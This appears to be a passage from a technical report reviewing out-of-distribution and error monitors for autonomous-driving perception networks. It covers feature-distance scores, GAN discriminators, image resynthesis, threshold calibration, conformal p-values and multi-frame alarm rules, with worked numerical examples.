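Mahalanobis distance takes this variation into account through the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which contains the variance of each feature and how the features vary together:

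$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_c)^T\Sigma_c^{-1}(x-\mu_c)}$$

Take two features with mean 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25 that do not vary together. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are:

$$d_M(2,0)=\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{4}}=1 \qquad d_M(0,2)=\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{0.25}}=4$$

The second point is more unusual because the training data rarely lie that far out in its direction. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, about 61% of the training data lie further out than the first point, but only about 0.03% lie further out than the second.

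The Gaussian assumption can fail when a class has several typical appearances. Suppose cars seen from the front have features near (−3, 0) and cars seen from the side have features near (3, 0). The mean is (0, 0), where there are no cars, yet an outlier there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the distance to the $k$-th closest training example $x_{(k)}$:

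$$d_k(x) = \|x-x_{(k)}\|$$

In the example, the outlier is about 3 units from its nearest neighbour. The disadvantage is that the car has to store and search the training features. The resource requirements below are for a network with 512 features, ten classes and 100,000 stored examples, and exclude calculating the features.

| Score | Multiplications per input | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, predicted class | About 1,000 | About 5,000 |
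| Mahalanobis, predicted class | About 260,000 | About 2.6 million |
| Nearest neighbour, full search | About 51 million | About 51 million |

Mahalanobis distance did not work well in a small test with dirty camera lenses. Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, applied it to the latent space of an image segmentation network. It separated soiled images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.769. They also ran each image through the encoder 32 times, with parts of the encoder randomly switched off, and measured how much the codes varied. This method reached 0.855 with one measure for the whole code and 0.946 with a separate measure for each latent variable.

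Arnez and colleagues suspect that the codes do not follow the Gaussian distribution that their distance calculation assumed. They tested on only 120 images and trained the final classifier on 140 known soiled images, so the figures do not measure how the methods would handle an unknown kind of fault. The 32 passes would also require a lot of computation in a car.

### Boundary examples from a GAN

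Nitsch and colleagues combined feature distances with a GAN. They trained the object classifier with the method of Lee and colleagues, in which the generator supplies false images at the edge of the training data. They changed the GAN's networks because the originals were unstable on driving data.

After training, developers no longer need the generator or the discriminator. They calculate the mean raw scores for each class and install only the classifier and these means in the car. Each object then goes through three steps:

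1. The classifier calculates the object's raw scores and predicts a class.
2. The monitor calculates the cosine similarity between these scores and the mean for that class.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold, the monitor flags the object.

This adds almost no computation, whereas Volkswagen's design has to run its discriminators on the road.

Nitsch and colleagues tested the method on objects cut out of KITTI, a set of driving recordings. The four familiar classes were cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and the unfamiliar (OOD) pictures came from ImageNet. Detection accuracy is the share of pictures that the monitor correctly sorts into familiar and unfamiliar at the best possible threshold. All values are percentages.

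| Training | Score | Detection accuracy | AUPR-in | AUPR-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without GAN | Softmax | 52.0 | 62.1 | 86.4 |
| Without GAN | Mahalanobis | 86.5 | 76.1 | 65.2 |
| Without GAN | Cosine | 86.2 | 81.3 | 80.1 |
| With GAN | Softmax | 84.6 | 79.0 | 94.7 |
| With GAN | Mahalanobis | 88.2 | 76.4 | 60.7 |
| With GAN | Cosine | 89.6 | 89.9 | 90.3 |

The main comparison is between two classifiers trained with a GAN, one using softmax and the other cosine similarity. Cosine similarity raised detection accuracy from 84.6% to 89.6% and AUPR-in from 79.0% to 89.9%. These gains measure the benefit of the distance, not of the GAN training, which both classifiers had.

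The two cosine rows isolate the GAN's contribution. It added 3.5 percentage points to detection accuracy, 8.5 to AUPR-in and 10.2 to AUPR-out. The classifier's accuracy on familiar objects fell slightly, from 94.1% to 93.3%.

On nuScenes, another driving dataset, the GAN improved the cosine detector less, raising detection accuracy by 2.2 points, AUPR-in by 2.7 and AUPR-out by 5.1. With GAN training, cosine similarity had slightly lower detection accuracy than softmax there (87.1% against 87.4%) but a far higher AUPR-in (91.5% against 75.0%).

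Softmax had the better AUPR-out on both datasets when the classifier trained with the GAN. Nitsch and colleagues suggest this is because some ImageNet pictures show familiar objects such as cars, which a good detector should accept even though they count as OOD in the test. They could not check this because the pictures had no labels.

The softmax baseline on KITTI may be weaker than it looks. It scores 84.61%, exactly the same as two other methods in the paper. This would happen if 84.61% of the test images came from ImageNet and the best threshold flagged every image. However, softmax without the GAN scores 52.0%, which would then be impossible because flagging every image would have scored higher. The paper does not resolve this conflict.

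The test was also easier than detecting a deer on the road. ImageNet pictures come from many cameras and sources, so they may differ from KITTI images in more than their content. The best threshold depends on the scores of both the familiar and the unfamiliar pictures, but a carmaker has to choose a threshold before knowing what the car will encounter.

A test on three pictures comes closer to the real task. Using the classifier trained on nuScenes, the cosine detector accepted an ordinary car and flagged both a beer bike and a horse-drawn carriage from Vienna. Softmax also flagged the beer bike but accepted the carriage as a car with high confidence. The examples illustrate the advantage of the cosine distance, but three pictures are too few to estimate a detection rate.

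The method can only flag objects that the classifier represents differently from familiar ones. If a deer produces nearly the same raw scores as a typical car, its cosine similarity to the car mean is close to 1. An input discriminator could in principle still detect the deer, since it learns from pixels rather than the classifier's scores. The method also only scores objects that another part of the system has already found and cut out, so an animal that this part fails to detect gets no score.

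### Feature distance in an object detector

Chen and Wang (2025) applied feature distance to whole frames in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis with Volvo Cars. They trained the object detector YOLOv5 on CARLA images. Their monitor measures the Euclidean distance between a frame's features and the centre of the training data. It uses the detector's own features, so the car does not need to run a second network.

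Images from one simulated town, Town10, mostly had distances of 180 to 200. Images from other towns had distances of 220 to 260, and unrelated photographs mostly had distances of 260 to 280. Chen and Wang chose a threshold of about 240 from a histogram of these distances. This threshold is in the middle of the range for the other towns, so the monitor would accept some of their images and flag others.

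The other towns may not have been unfamiliar to the object detector. The thesis describes training on seven CARLA maps but treats only Town10 as in-distribution in this comparison. If the detector was also trained on the other towns, flags on their images would be false alarms.

Chen and Wang also added noise to the images and compared feature distance with the quality of the object detector's output. They measured quality by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detected and true objects divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for a perfect match. The distance rose and the IoU fell as the noise increased, for two types of noise and in several towns. This evidence is useful because a monitor should above all warn when the module is likely to fail.

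The test of the threshold is much less convincing. For noisy images with distances between 235 and 245, removing the flagged ones raised the mean IoU from 0.0284 to 0.0354. Chen and Wang call this a 24.6% improvement, but the average rose because the worst images were removed, not because the object detector did better on any image. The images that the monitor accepted still had a mean IoU below 0.04, so a threshold of 240 let through frames on which the object detector had almost completely failed.

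## Monitoring the output and its match with the input

Chen and Wang's monitor compared only features with the training data. A monitor can also score the output, as Volkswagen's two output discriminators do, or check whether the output fits the camera frame.

### Scoring a label map or a list of boxes

Some AI modules output a label map, which assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. To prepare it for a discriminator, developers can split it into one layer per class, with a 1 where the class applies and a 0 elsewhere. A map of 1024 by 512 pixels with 19 classes becomes about 10 million numbers, which a discriminator can process like an image with 19 colour channels.

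A list of boxes is harder to feed into the discriminator because its length varies and its order has no meaning. Developers could give the discriminator a fixed number of slots, sort the objects by distance and leave unused slots empty. Alternatively, they could run every object through the same small network and add up the results, which makes the order irrelevant.

Either kind of discriminator could learn which shapes and positions are typical. It might then flag a pedestrian six metres tall, a car above the rooftops or two lorries in the same place. If it receives several consecutive outputs, it might also flag a cyclist who disappears for one frame.

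Hand-written rules can do some of this monitoring without a GAN. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) describes monitors that check the position and aspect ratio of bounding boxes, or look for objects that appear and disappear between images. According to the paper, such checks require expert knowledge and are specific to one application. A discriminator could learn similar regularities from data, but an engineer would find it harder to work out why it flagged an output.

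### False outputs from a generator or from the module

What a discriminator learns about outputs depends on its false examples. Volkswagen's come from a generator. In adversarial semantic segmentation, a way of training networks that produce label maps, the segmentation network takes the generator's place. It turns camera images into label maps, and the discriminator learns to tell these maps from human ones. The best discriminator for this task is:

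$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{GT}}(y)}{p_{\text{GT}}(y)+p_{\text{M}}(y)}$$

Here $p_{\text{GT}}$ is the density of outputs in the ground truth, and $p_{\text{M}}$ is their density among the module's outputs. The same formula applies to object lists. Suppose the module often splits articulated lorries in two, so that one in 100 of its lists contains a tractor unit directly in front of a separate trailer. If only one in 10,000 human lists contains this pattern, $D^*$ is about 0.01 for it. A generator that imitates human lists well would produce the pattern as rarely as people do, so its discriminator would output 0.5 for it.

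In adversarial segmentation, the discriminator learns the module's typical errors because the module's outputs serve as false examples. But the purpose of this training is to improve the segmentation network, which learns to produce maps that the discriminator accepts. If this works, the errors become harder to recognise and the discriminator becomes less useful as a monitor. Developers who want a monitor would do better to finish training the module first and then train the discriminator on its outputs, preferably for images from outside the module's training set, because the module makes more errors on those.

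Some output errors look ordinary. If 60% of human lists and 61% of the module's lists describe an empty road, $D^*$ for a list describing an empty road is 0.496, whether or not someone is standing in the road.

### A pedestrian on an "empty road"

Suppose the camera shows a familiar street with a pedestrian, and the module reports an empty road. The input discriminator accepts the frame because the training data contain many streets with pedestrians. The output discriminators accept the list because empty roads are also common in the training data. Only a monitor that receives both the frame and the list can detect the contradiction.

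A developer could train a discriminator on pairs. The real examples would be frames with their own ground truth, and the false ones would be frames with the ground truth of another, randomly chosen frame. The best discriminator is then:

$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x,y)+p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If 10% of frames show a pedestrian and 60% of lists describe an empty road, 6% of the random pairs combine the two. Labelling mistakes might produce the same combination in one of every 10,000 real pairs. If we treat all such pairs alike, $D^*$ is about 0.002 for them. If 10% of lists contain a pedestrian, $D^*$ is about 0.91 for pairs in which both the frame and the list contain one.

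In a random pair, the input and output usually differ in many ways, so the discriminator could reject most of these pairs without noticing a single missing person. Developers would also need subtler false pairs, such as an input and its correct list with one pedestrian deleted. The discriminator would then have to find pedestrians itself. If it overlooks people in dark clothing for the same reason as the module does, it will still accept a list that omits them.

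### An adversarial autoencoder for images and labels

Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, in *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), modelled input and output together by making the reconstruction of an image depend on its predicted class. Their network has three parts:

- The encoder turns an image $x$ into a class label and a code. The code describes everything else about the image, such as the slant of the handwriting.
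- The decoder turns the label and the code into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
- The discriminator receives codes, not images. It learns to tell the encoder's codes from random draws from a standard Gaussian, while the encoder learns to fool it.

The discriminator is needed only in training. The distance score is the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|$. If the encoder labels a 4 as a 9, the decoder should draw a 9 in similar handwriting, which will differ from the input. This check works only if the decoder relies on the label. If the code also contains the shape of the digit, the decoder can draw the 4 correctly despite the wrong label. Forcing the codes into a Gaussian distribution discourages this but does not rule it out.

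Cai and colleagues also tested a score that gives more weight to pixels that influence the classification:

$$A(x) = \|w\cdot(x-\hat{x})\|, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_y}{\partial x}$$

The weight $w$ is the rate at which the softmax value $S_y$ of the predicted class changes with each pixel. For example, if one pixel has an error of 3 and a weight of 0.1, and another has an error of 1 and a weight of 2, weighting changes the score from about 3.2, almost all from the first pixel, to about 2.0, almost all from the second. Errors in an irrelevant background therefore count for less, but errors on a pedestrian who has little effect on the classifier's output would also count for less, which is a drawback for a monitor.

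For each image, the monitor generates ten reconstructions and uses a conformal test to compare their errors with those of familiar images. The ranges below cover both scores and two ways of combining the ten results.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | The same digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.998–0.999 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | 1.000 |
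| Six classes of handwritten digits | The other four | 0.931–0.943 |
| Six classes of house numbers | The other four | 0.821–0.847 |
| Six classes of small photographs (CIFAR-10) | The other four | 0.683–0.692 |
| Vibrations of a gearbox under low load | The same gearbox under high load | 0.674–0.693 |

The detector recognised a change of image style almost perfectly but was much worse at finding new kinds of objects in photographs. OpenGAN-0's feature discriminator reached 0.973 in a similar test, although Kong and Ramanan used real outliers to select it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other methods score higher on unknown classes but point out that their network is shallower and therefore faster. Weighting the pixels did not consistently improve the results.

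None of the tests isolates the benefit of including the output. Cai and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, and they did not test familiar images with wrong labels, where a joint model should help most. The classifier is also part of the autoencoder, so to monitor a separate AI module, developers would have to give the decoder that module's label instead. For a street scene, that label would be a list of objects rather than the single class used for a digit.

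Checking one image took 21 to 24 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card, but the images were small pictures of digits. The group's driving tests used other detectors. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) uses networks that model only the input to monitor an emergency braking system and a self-driving controller in simulation. The module's output could at most influence each pixel's weight.

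### Rebuilding the street from its labels

A label map contains enough information to draw a rough picture of the street. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, used this to check the map against the camera image:

1. A segmentation network turns the camera image into a label map.
2. A GAN's generator, called pix2pixHD, turns the label map into an artificial image.
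3. A third network, the discrepancy network, compares the two images, with the label map as additional input, and gives each pixel an anomaly score.

If the segmentation network labels a pedestrian as road, the generator draws tarmac, and comparing the generated image with the input should reveal the person. The label map does not store colours or textures, so the generator may draw a correctly labelled red car in blue. Subtracting one image from the other would therefore not work, and the discrepancy network has to learn which differences indicate a wrong label.

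Lis and colleagues trained the network by assigning a wrong class to randomly chosen objects in correct label maps and generating images from the altered maps. The network learned to mark the altered objects. Like a discriminator trained on subtly wrong pairs, it can be trained without examples of unfamiliar objects.

The method was tested on Lost and Found, a dataset of cargo, toys and other small items on streets, and on 60 images from the internet with obstacles such as animals, rocks and lost tyres. On both datasets and with two different segmentation networks, it achieved a higher AUROC than two methods based on the segmentation network's uncertainty and one that reconstructs patches of road with an autoencoder. All methods scored higher overall on Lost and Found when the test covered only the road, because buildings and vegetation cause many false alarms.

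A simpler variant used the labels without the artificial image. It was less accurate but still competitive. Much of the benefit may therefore come from simply comparing the image with the labels, and a pair discriminator might work without a generator in the car.

Lis and colleagues say that false alarms would be a distraction in real driving. The method flagged some correctly labelled objects that looked unusual, such as an odd fence or a dark sky. It also missed some animals that the segmentation network had labelled as people. The car would at least detect that something was there, but it would predict that the animal would move like a person.

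The method does not transfer directly to Volkswagen's object list. A list of boxes contains no information about the road surface, the buildings or the sky, so a generator would have to invent most of the picture.

Later work changed what the artificial image is based on. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) starts from the area that an earlier stage identified as drivable. It removes one patch of road at a time, fills the gap to match the surroundings and compares the result with the original. If the patch contained an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and the difference is large. This method checks only whether the supposed road is really road, so it would not reveal that the module has mistaken a deer beside the road for a car.

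In the bachelor's thesis *Anomaly Detection in the Latent Space of VAEs*, Klaus (2022) used discrepancy maps as additional input to a variational autoencoder. The detector found almost all images with unfamiliar objects but also had a high false alarm rate. Dario and colleagues (2026) list four kinds of output and feature monitors. Resynthesis is not among them, but they call their list incomplete.

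*Trust Your Generator* (2024) applies a similar idea to classification. A GAN's generator rebuilds the image from the classifier's features and predicted class, and a trained monitor receives the original image, the rebuilt one and the features. In tests on CIFAR-10, the rebuilt image and the features together raised the monitor's accuracy by only about 4%, while removing the original image lowered it by about 25%. The monitor had also trained on blurred, manipulated and foreign images like many of those in the tests. The classifier's mistakes on familiar images were the hardest to detect.

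### Unfamiliar data and wrong outputs

Those mistakes are central to a dispute about what monitors are for. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should detect wrong outputs, whether or not the input is familiar. They define the scope of a module $f$ as the set of inputs for which its output equals the correct answer $\Omega(x)$:

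$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal monitor flags everything outside this set. An OOD monitor instead flags everything outside the training distribution, so it can reject correct outputs on unfamiliar data and accept wrong outputs on familiar data.

Guérin and colleagues also consider the boundary of the training distribution too vague. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images, a classifier's accuracy fell to 80% at one brightness level and 38% at a higher one. Nothing in the images determines the level at which they become unfamiliar.

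A perfect OOD detector was simulated in 54 tests, using 27 sets of unfamiliar data and two types of classifier. Even when the unfamiliar data consisted of new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors in most tests. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated, and it also rejected many correct outputs. The ranking of six real monitors depended on whether they were scored on detecting unfamiliar data or errors.

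The 7% depends on how much of the test data is unfamiliar, and on the road it could be far worse. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the module gets all of those wrong and 5% of the familiar frames wrong. Out of a million frames, it would make 1,000 errors on unfamiliar data and 49,950 on familiar data, so a perfect OOD detector would catch only 2% of the errors.

Detecting unfamiliar data is still useful. Developers can measure the 5% error rate before they sell the car and design the driving function to tolerate it, for example by combining several frames or sensors, but they cannot measure the error rate for situations they have never recorded.

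Guérin and colleagues fitted a monitor only to training images that the classifier had labelled correctly. This easy change raised the share of errors it detected from 75% to 77%, with almost the same precision. Volkswagen's output discriminator could likewise be trained only on correct outputs. It would then be less likely to accept the module's recurring errors, but comparing its score with the ground-truth score would no longer reveal those errors.

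Their definition is clearer for classification than for object detection, where a predicted box rarely matches the true one exactly. Developers have to decide how much the two boxes must overlap, and whether missing one distant pedestrian makes the whole output wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, adopts the definition for classifiers.

### Do OOD detectors measure unfamiliarity?

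Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many OOD detectors do not measure whether data are unfamiliar, because they rely on a classifier that learned only to separate familiar classes. For example, a classifier for cars and trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from both.

In one test, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had to identify dogs as unfamiliar to a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped. Classifier confidence was also unreliable. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors based on confidence accepted on average more than 60% of the unfamiliar images when the threshold accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

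Li and colleagues also tested an extra class for unfamiliar data. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters or mice, which resemble the familiar classes more.

Modelling the training data directly does not solve the problem either. In another example, familiar and unfamiliar numbers follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. A monitor that scores numbers by their density under the correct model of the familiar data has an AUROC of about 0.86. If the model's centre is wrongly placed far below zero, the AUROC rises to about 0.92 because the monitor then gives larger numbers higher distance scores. The best detector compares the familiar density with the unfamiliar one. A GAN discriminator makes this comparison only if the generator's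 fakes resemble the unfamiliar data.

The two criticisms have different consequences for confidence scores. An ambiguous but familiar image, such as one with several objects, often gets a low confidence score. Li and colleagues count a flag on such an image as a false alarm, while Guérin and colleagues would count it as a success if the classifier had chosen the wrong label. If a module can learn to handle mild changes such as noise, Li and colleagues would often rather make the module more robust than have a monitor flag them.

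### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario, Guérin and colleagues keep both kinds of monitor, but reserve the term "OOD monitor" for those that check only the input. They group monitors that use the module's features or outputs separately, and developers should judge these by the errors they catch. Under this scheme, Volkswagen's input discriminator is an OOD monitor, and developers should test its output discriminators on wrong object lists.

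Their experiment used an object detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range. Another compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges with those of the training images. A third checked whether the detector's internal values were within the ranges recorded for correct detections.

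The detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The first three columns of numbers are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
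| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they catch nearly half of the errors. But they also reject about 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would catch errors in 8.2% of all images, not much less than the 9.7% the monitors achieved. The input monitor alone did hardly better than random rejection, and only the internal values clearly indicated errors.

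The result reversed when the researchers damaged the images. With heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The input monitor rejected all of them, while the monitor of internal values caught errors on only 4.7%. Dario and colleagues explain that noise that disrupts the detector also disrupts a monitor that depends on it. This supports keeping an independent input monitor, at least for severe sensor faults.

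In heavy fog, a less favourable case, the detector still gave the correct output on about 71% of the images, but the input monitor rejected 95% of them. This monitor uses four simple image properties as a crude test of familiarity, and a GAN discriminator might do better or worse. Dario and colleagues consider the false alarms of all three monitors too frequent for safety-critical use.

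## Setting the thresholds

Volkswagen's rules compare each distance score with a threshold, but the application gives no method for choosing one. Developers can set thresholds using only familiar data, which controls the false alarm rate, or they can use examples of unfamiliar data as well. Either way, they first have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable in a car.

### False alarms per hour

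A camera running at 30 Hz delivers 108,000 frames an hour. Researchers often compare detectors at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar data, as Lee and colleagues did. On an ordinary drive, a detector set to this threshold would flag 5,400 frames an hour, or three every two seconds. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag 108 frames an hour, or about one every 33 seconds.

When unfamiliar frames are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, only about 0.9% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or ten false alarms an hour.

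False alarms on the road probably come in clusters. At a rate of 1%, the monitor flags 1,080 familiar frames an hour, which could all come from 36 seconds in one tunnel. A passenger would experience this as a single false alarm, so developers should count separate alarms as well as flagged frames.

### A percentile of calibration scores

The simplest method needs only familiar data:

1. Set aside a calibration set of recordings that neither the AI module nor the discriminators train on.
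2. Run the finished monitor on these recordings and sort the scores.
3. Choose a false alarm rate and place the threshold so that this share of the scores lies above it.

With 10,000 calibration frames and a target of 1%, the threshold lies just below the 100th-highest score. With a target of 0.1%, it lies just below the tenth-highest, so a few odd frames can change it a lot.

Training data cannot replace the calibration set. A discriminator learns to give its training frames low distance scores, and a large network can memorise them, so new frames of equally familiar scenes tend to score higher. If 1% of the training frames but 4% of new familiar frames score above 0.60, a threshold of 0.60 causes 4,320 false alarms an hour instead of the intended 1,080.

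The AI module also makes fewer mistakes on its own training frames, so developers would have to calibrate the thresholds of both Volkswagen output discriminators on the module's object lists for held-out frames. Human labels would be unsuitable for calibrating the ground-truth discriminator, because it receives the module's lists in the car. If the difference in format between labels and lists raised every score, calibrating on the module's lists would raise the threshold too and prevent constant alarms, but it would not make the discriminator better at recognising wrong lists.

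The way developers split their recordings into training and calibration data also affects the calibration scores. Cai and Koutsoukos shuffle their images before splitting them. With video, shuffling can put two almost identical frames, recorded a fraction of a second apart, in different sets. The calibration scores are then nearly as low as the training scores. Assigning each drive entirely to one set avoids this.

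### SelfOracle's fitted curve

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, fit a smooth curve to the scores instead of counting them. Their monitor, SelfOracle, reconstructs each camera frame with an autoencoder and uses the mean squared pixel error as the distance score. If the pixel errors are roughly normal, this score roughly follows a Gamma distribution, which has one peak and a longer tail towards high values:

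$$f(x) = \frac{\beta^\alpha}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,x^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta x}$$

The procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate the reconstruction error for every frame of normal driving.
2. Find the shape $\alpha$ and rate $\beta$ that make these errors most probable.
3. Choose a false alarm rate $\varepsilon$ and set the threshold $\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$, where $F(x)$ is the share of the distribution up to $x$.

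In one example, Stocco and Calzana obtained $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$. The mean error is then about 0.038, and the threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% false alarm rate, 0.065 for 1% and 0.076 for 0.1%.

The curve continues beyond the highest recorded error, so it gives a threshold even for very low false-alarm rates. For one false alarm an hour at 30 Hz, the threshold would be about 0.096, but this value depends on the assumed shape of the tail. If the errors actually followed a log-normal distribution, which is also skewed, with the same mean and standard deviation, the threshold for 1% would give a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%. The threshold for one false alarm an hour would give nearly ten an hour.

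SelfOracle fits the curve to errors on the autoencoder's own training images, which should make the threshold too low. The tests did not show this problem, perhaps because the simulated car drove the same three tracks as in training. In unchanged conditions, the version with a variational autoencoder had a false alarm rate of 4.6% for a target of 5%, and 0.2% for a target of 1%. Stocco and Calzana take the close match at 5% as support for the Gamma distribution. However, the match may be partly luck, because the target applies to single frames, while the measured rate counts windows of 30 frames, about three seconds each. SelfOracle also averages the error over several frames before comparing it with the threshold, which reduces random peaks.

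With rain, snow, fog or changing daylight, the false alarm rates rose to 11.9% and 5.2%. Even the lower rate corresponds to about 60 falsely flagged windows an hour. Stocco and Calzana count a flag as false if the car neither crashed nor left the road soon afterwards, so many of these flags would be correct for a monitor meant to report unfamiliar data. SelfOracle detected almost nothing with target false alarm rates below 1%, so a stricter threshold did not solve the problem.

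### Thresholds tuned on known outliers

Developers who have examples of unfamiliar data can weigh missed outliers against false alarms directly. In the invented table of ten frames, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 detects the mattress but adds two false alarms. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. But if only one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the same change adds about 13,000 false alarms for each extra detection. Developers therefore have to weight the examples by how often they expect to meet such frames on the road.

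Cai and Koutsoukos tuned a monitor for an emergency braking system on 200 simulated approaches to a stopped car. In 92 of them, the rain became heavier than in the training data. They searched for settings with an average delay below 25 frames and fewer than two false alarms.

This is less strict than it sounds, because the normal approach illustrated in the paper lasts seven seconds, and 108 of that length total less than 13 minutes. One false alarm in that time would be a rate of nearly five an hour. The settings also suit gradually increasing rain and may not suit a deer. Similarly, a discriminator version selected with one set of outliers may fail on another.

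### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns a distance score into a rank among the calibration scores. If $s(x)$ is the score of the new frame and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the calibration scores, then:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Here, # is the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one. If four of 999 calibration frames score at least as high as the new frame, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A monitor with a 1% target flags the frame because 0.005 is below 0.01. This is almost the same as taking a percentile, except that the new frame counts as a member of the set.

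This small change makes an exact guarantee possible. If the new frame is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 frames, it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. This holds regardless of how the discriminator works or how its scores are distributed. The guarantee does not ensure good detection, since a discriminator that outputs random numbers also satisfies it but detects only 1% of unfamiliar frames.

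With $n$ calibration frames, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For a target of one false alarm an hour, developers would need at least 107,999 calibration frames, because with fewer the monitor could never flag anything.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. A carmaker has one calibration set, and it may be an unlucky one. For independent calibration data and continuous scores, the actual false alarm rate at a target $\alpha$ follows a known distribution:

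$$\text{false alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\, n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

With 1,600 calibration frames and a target of 1%, $\ell$ is 16, so the monitor flags scores above the 16th-highest. About 3% of possible calibration sets would give a false alarm rate above 1.5%. Developers can raise the threshold to the 11th-highest score, which keeps the rate below 1% for more than 90% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues adjust all p-values at once to give a similar assurance for every threshold. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. Because the adjustment raises p-values, the monitor detects fewer outliers.

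### Why video breaks the guarantee

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines a sequence as exchangeable if no reordering changes its probability distribution. Frames drawn independently from one fixed distribution meet this condition.

In video from a drive, a tunnel frame usually follows another tunnel frame, and shuffling the frames would destroy this pattern. In the braking simulation, which ran at 20 frames a second, Cai and Koutsoukos found that distance scores were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation below 0.1, only for frames more than nine apart, or about half a second.

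The calibration set has the same problem. If 100,000 frames come from 20 drives and only one drive includes a tunnel, the set contains thousands of frames of the same tunnel. The Beta formula with $n = 100{,}000$ would make the false alarm rate look far more certain than it is.

### Evidence from several frames

A monitor can wait for several suspicious frames before it raises an alarm. Under a k-of-n rule, at least $k$ of the last $n$ frames must exceed the threshold. For three of five frames, a false alarm rate of 1% per frame and independent errors, the probability of a false alarm is:

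$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.01^j\,0.99^{5-j} \approx 0.00001$$

If frames exceeded the threshold independently of each other, the rule would falsely flag about one window an hour at 30 Hz. With a detection rate of 90% per frame, it would detect 99% of unfamiliar windows. But if all five frames always exceed the threshold together, the false alarm rate stays at 1% and the detection rate at 90%. Real video lies between these two cases.

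Using frames half a second apart makes their errors more independent but takes longer. Three such frames span one second.

| Waiting time | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 frames at 30 Hz (0.1 s) | 1.4 m | 3.6 m |
| 10 frames at 30 Hz (0.33 s) | 4.6 m | 12 m |
| 3 frames half a second apart (1 s) | 14 m | 36 m |

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, also takes into account how far each frame departs from normal:

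$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + m_t - \delta)$$

Here $m_t$ is the evidence from frame $t$, and $\delta$ is an allowance that the evidence from normal frames should rarely exceed. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold $\tau$. Suppose $\delta$ is 6, $\tau$ is 20 and the evidence from five frames is 2, 3, 12, 14 and 15. Then $S_t$ is 0, 0, 6, 14 and 23, so the alarm comes at the fifth frame. Raising $\delta$ or $\tau$ reduces false alarms but delays detection.

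The four detectors that Cai and Koutsoukos tested detected unfamiliar input in less than 20 frames, or one second. The simulated car started at 90 to 100 km/h, about 100 metres from the stopped car. At 100 km/h, it would cover almost 28 metres in one second. But the rain increased gradually, so the first frames counted as unfamiliar barely differed from familiar ones. A sudden change could be quicker to detect.

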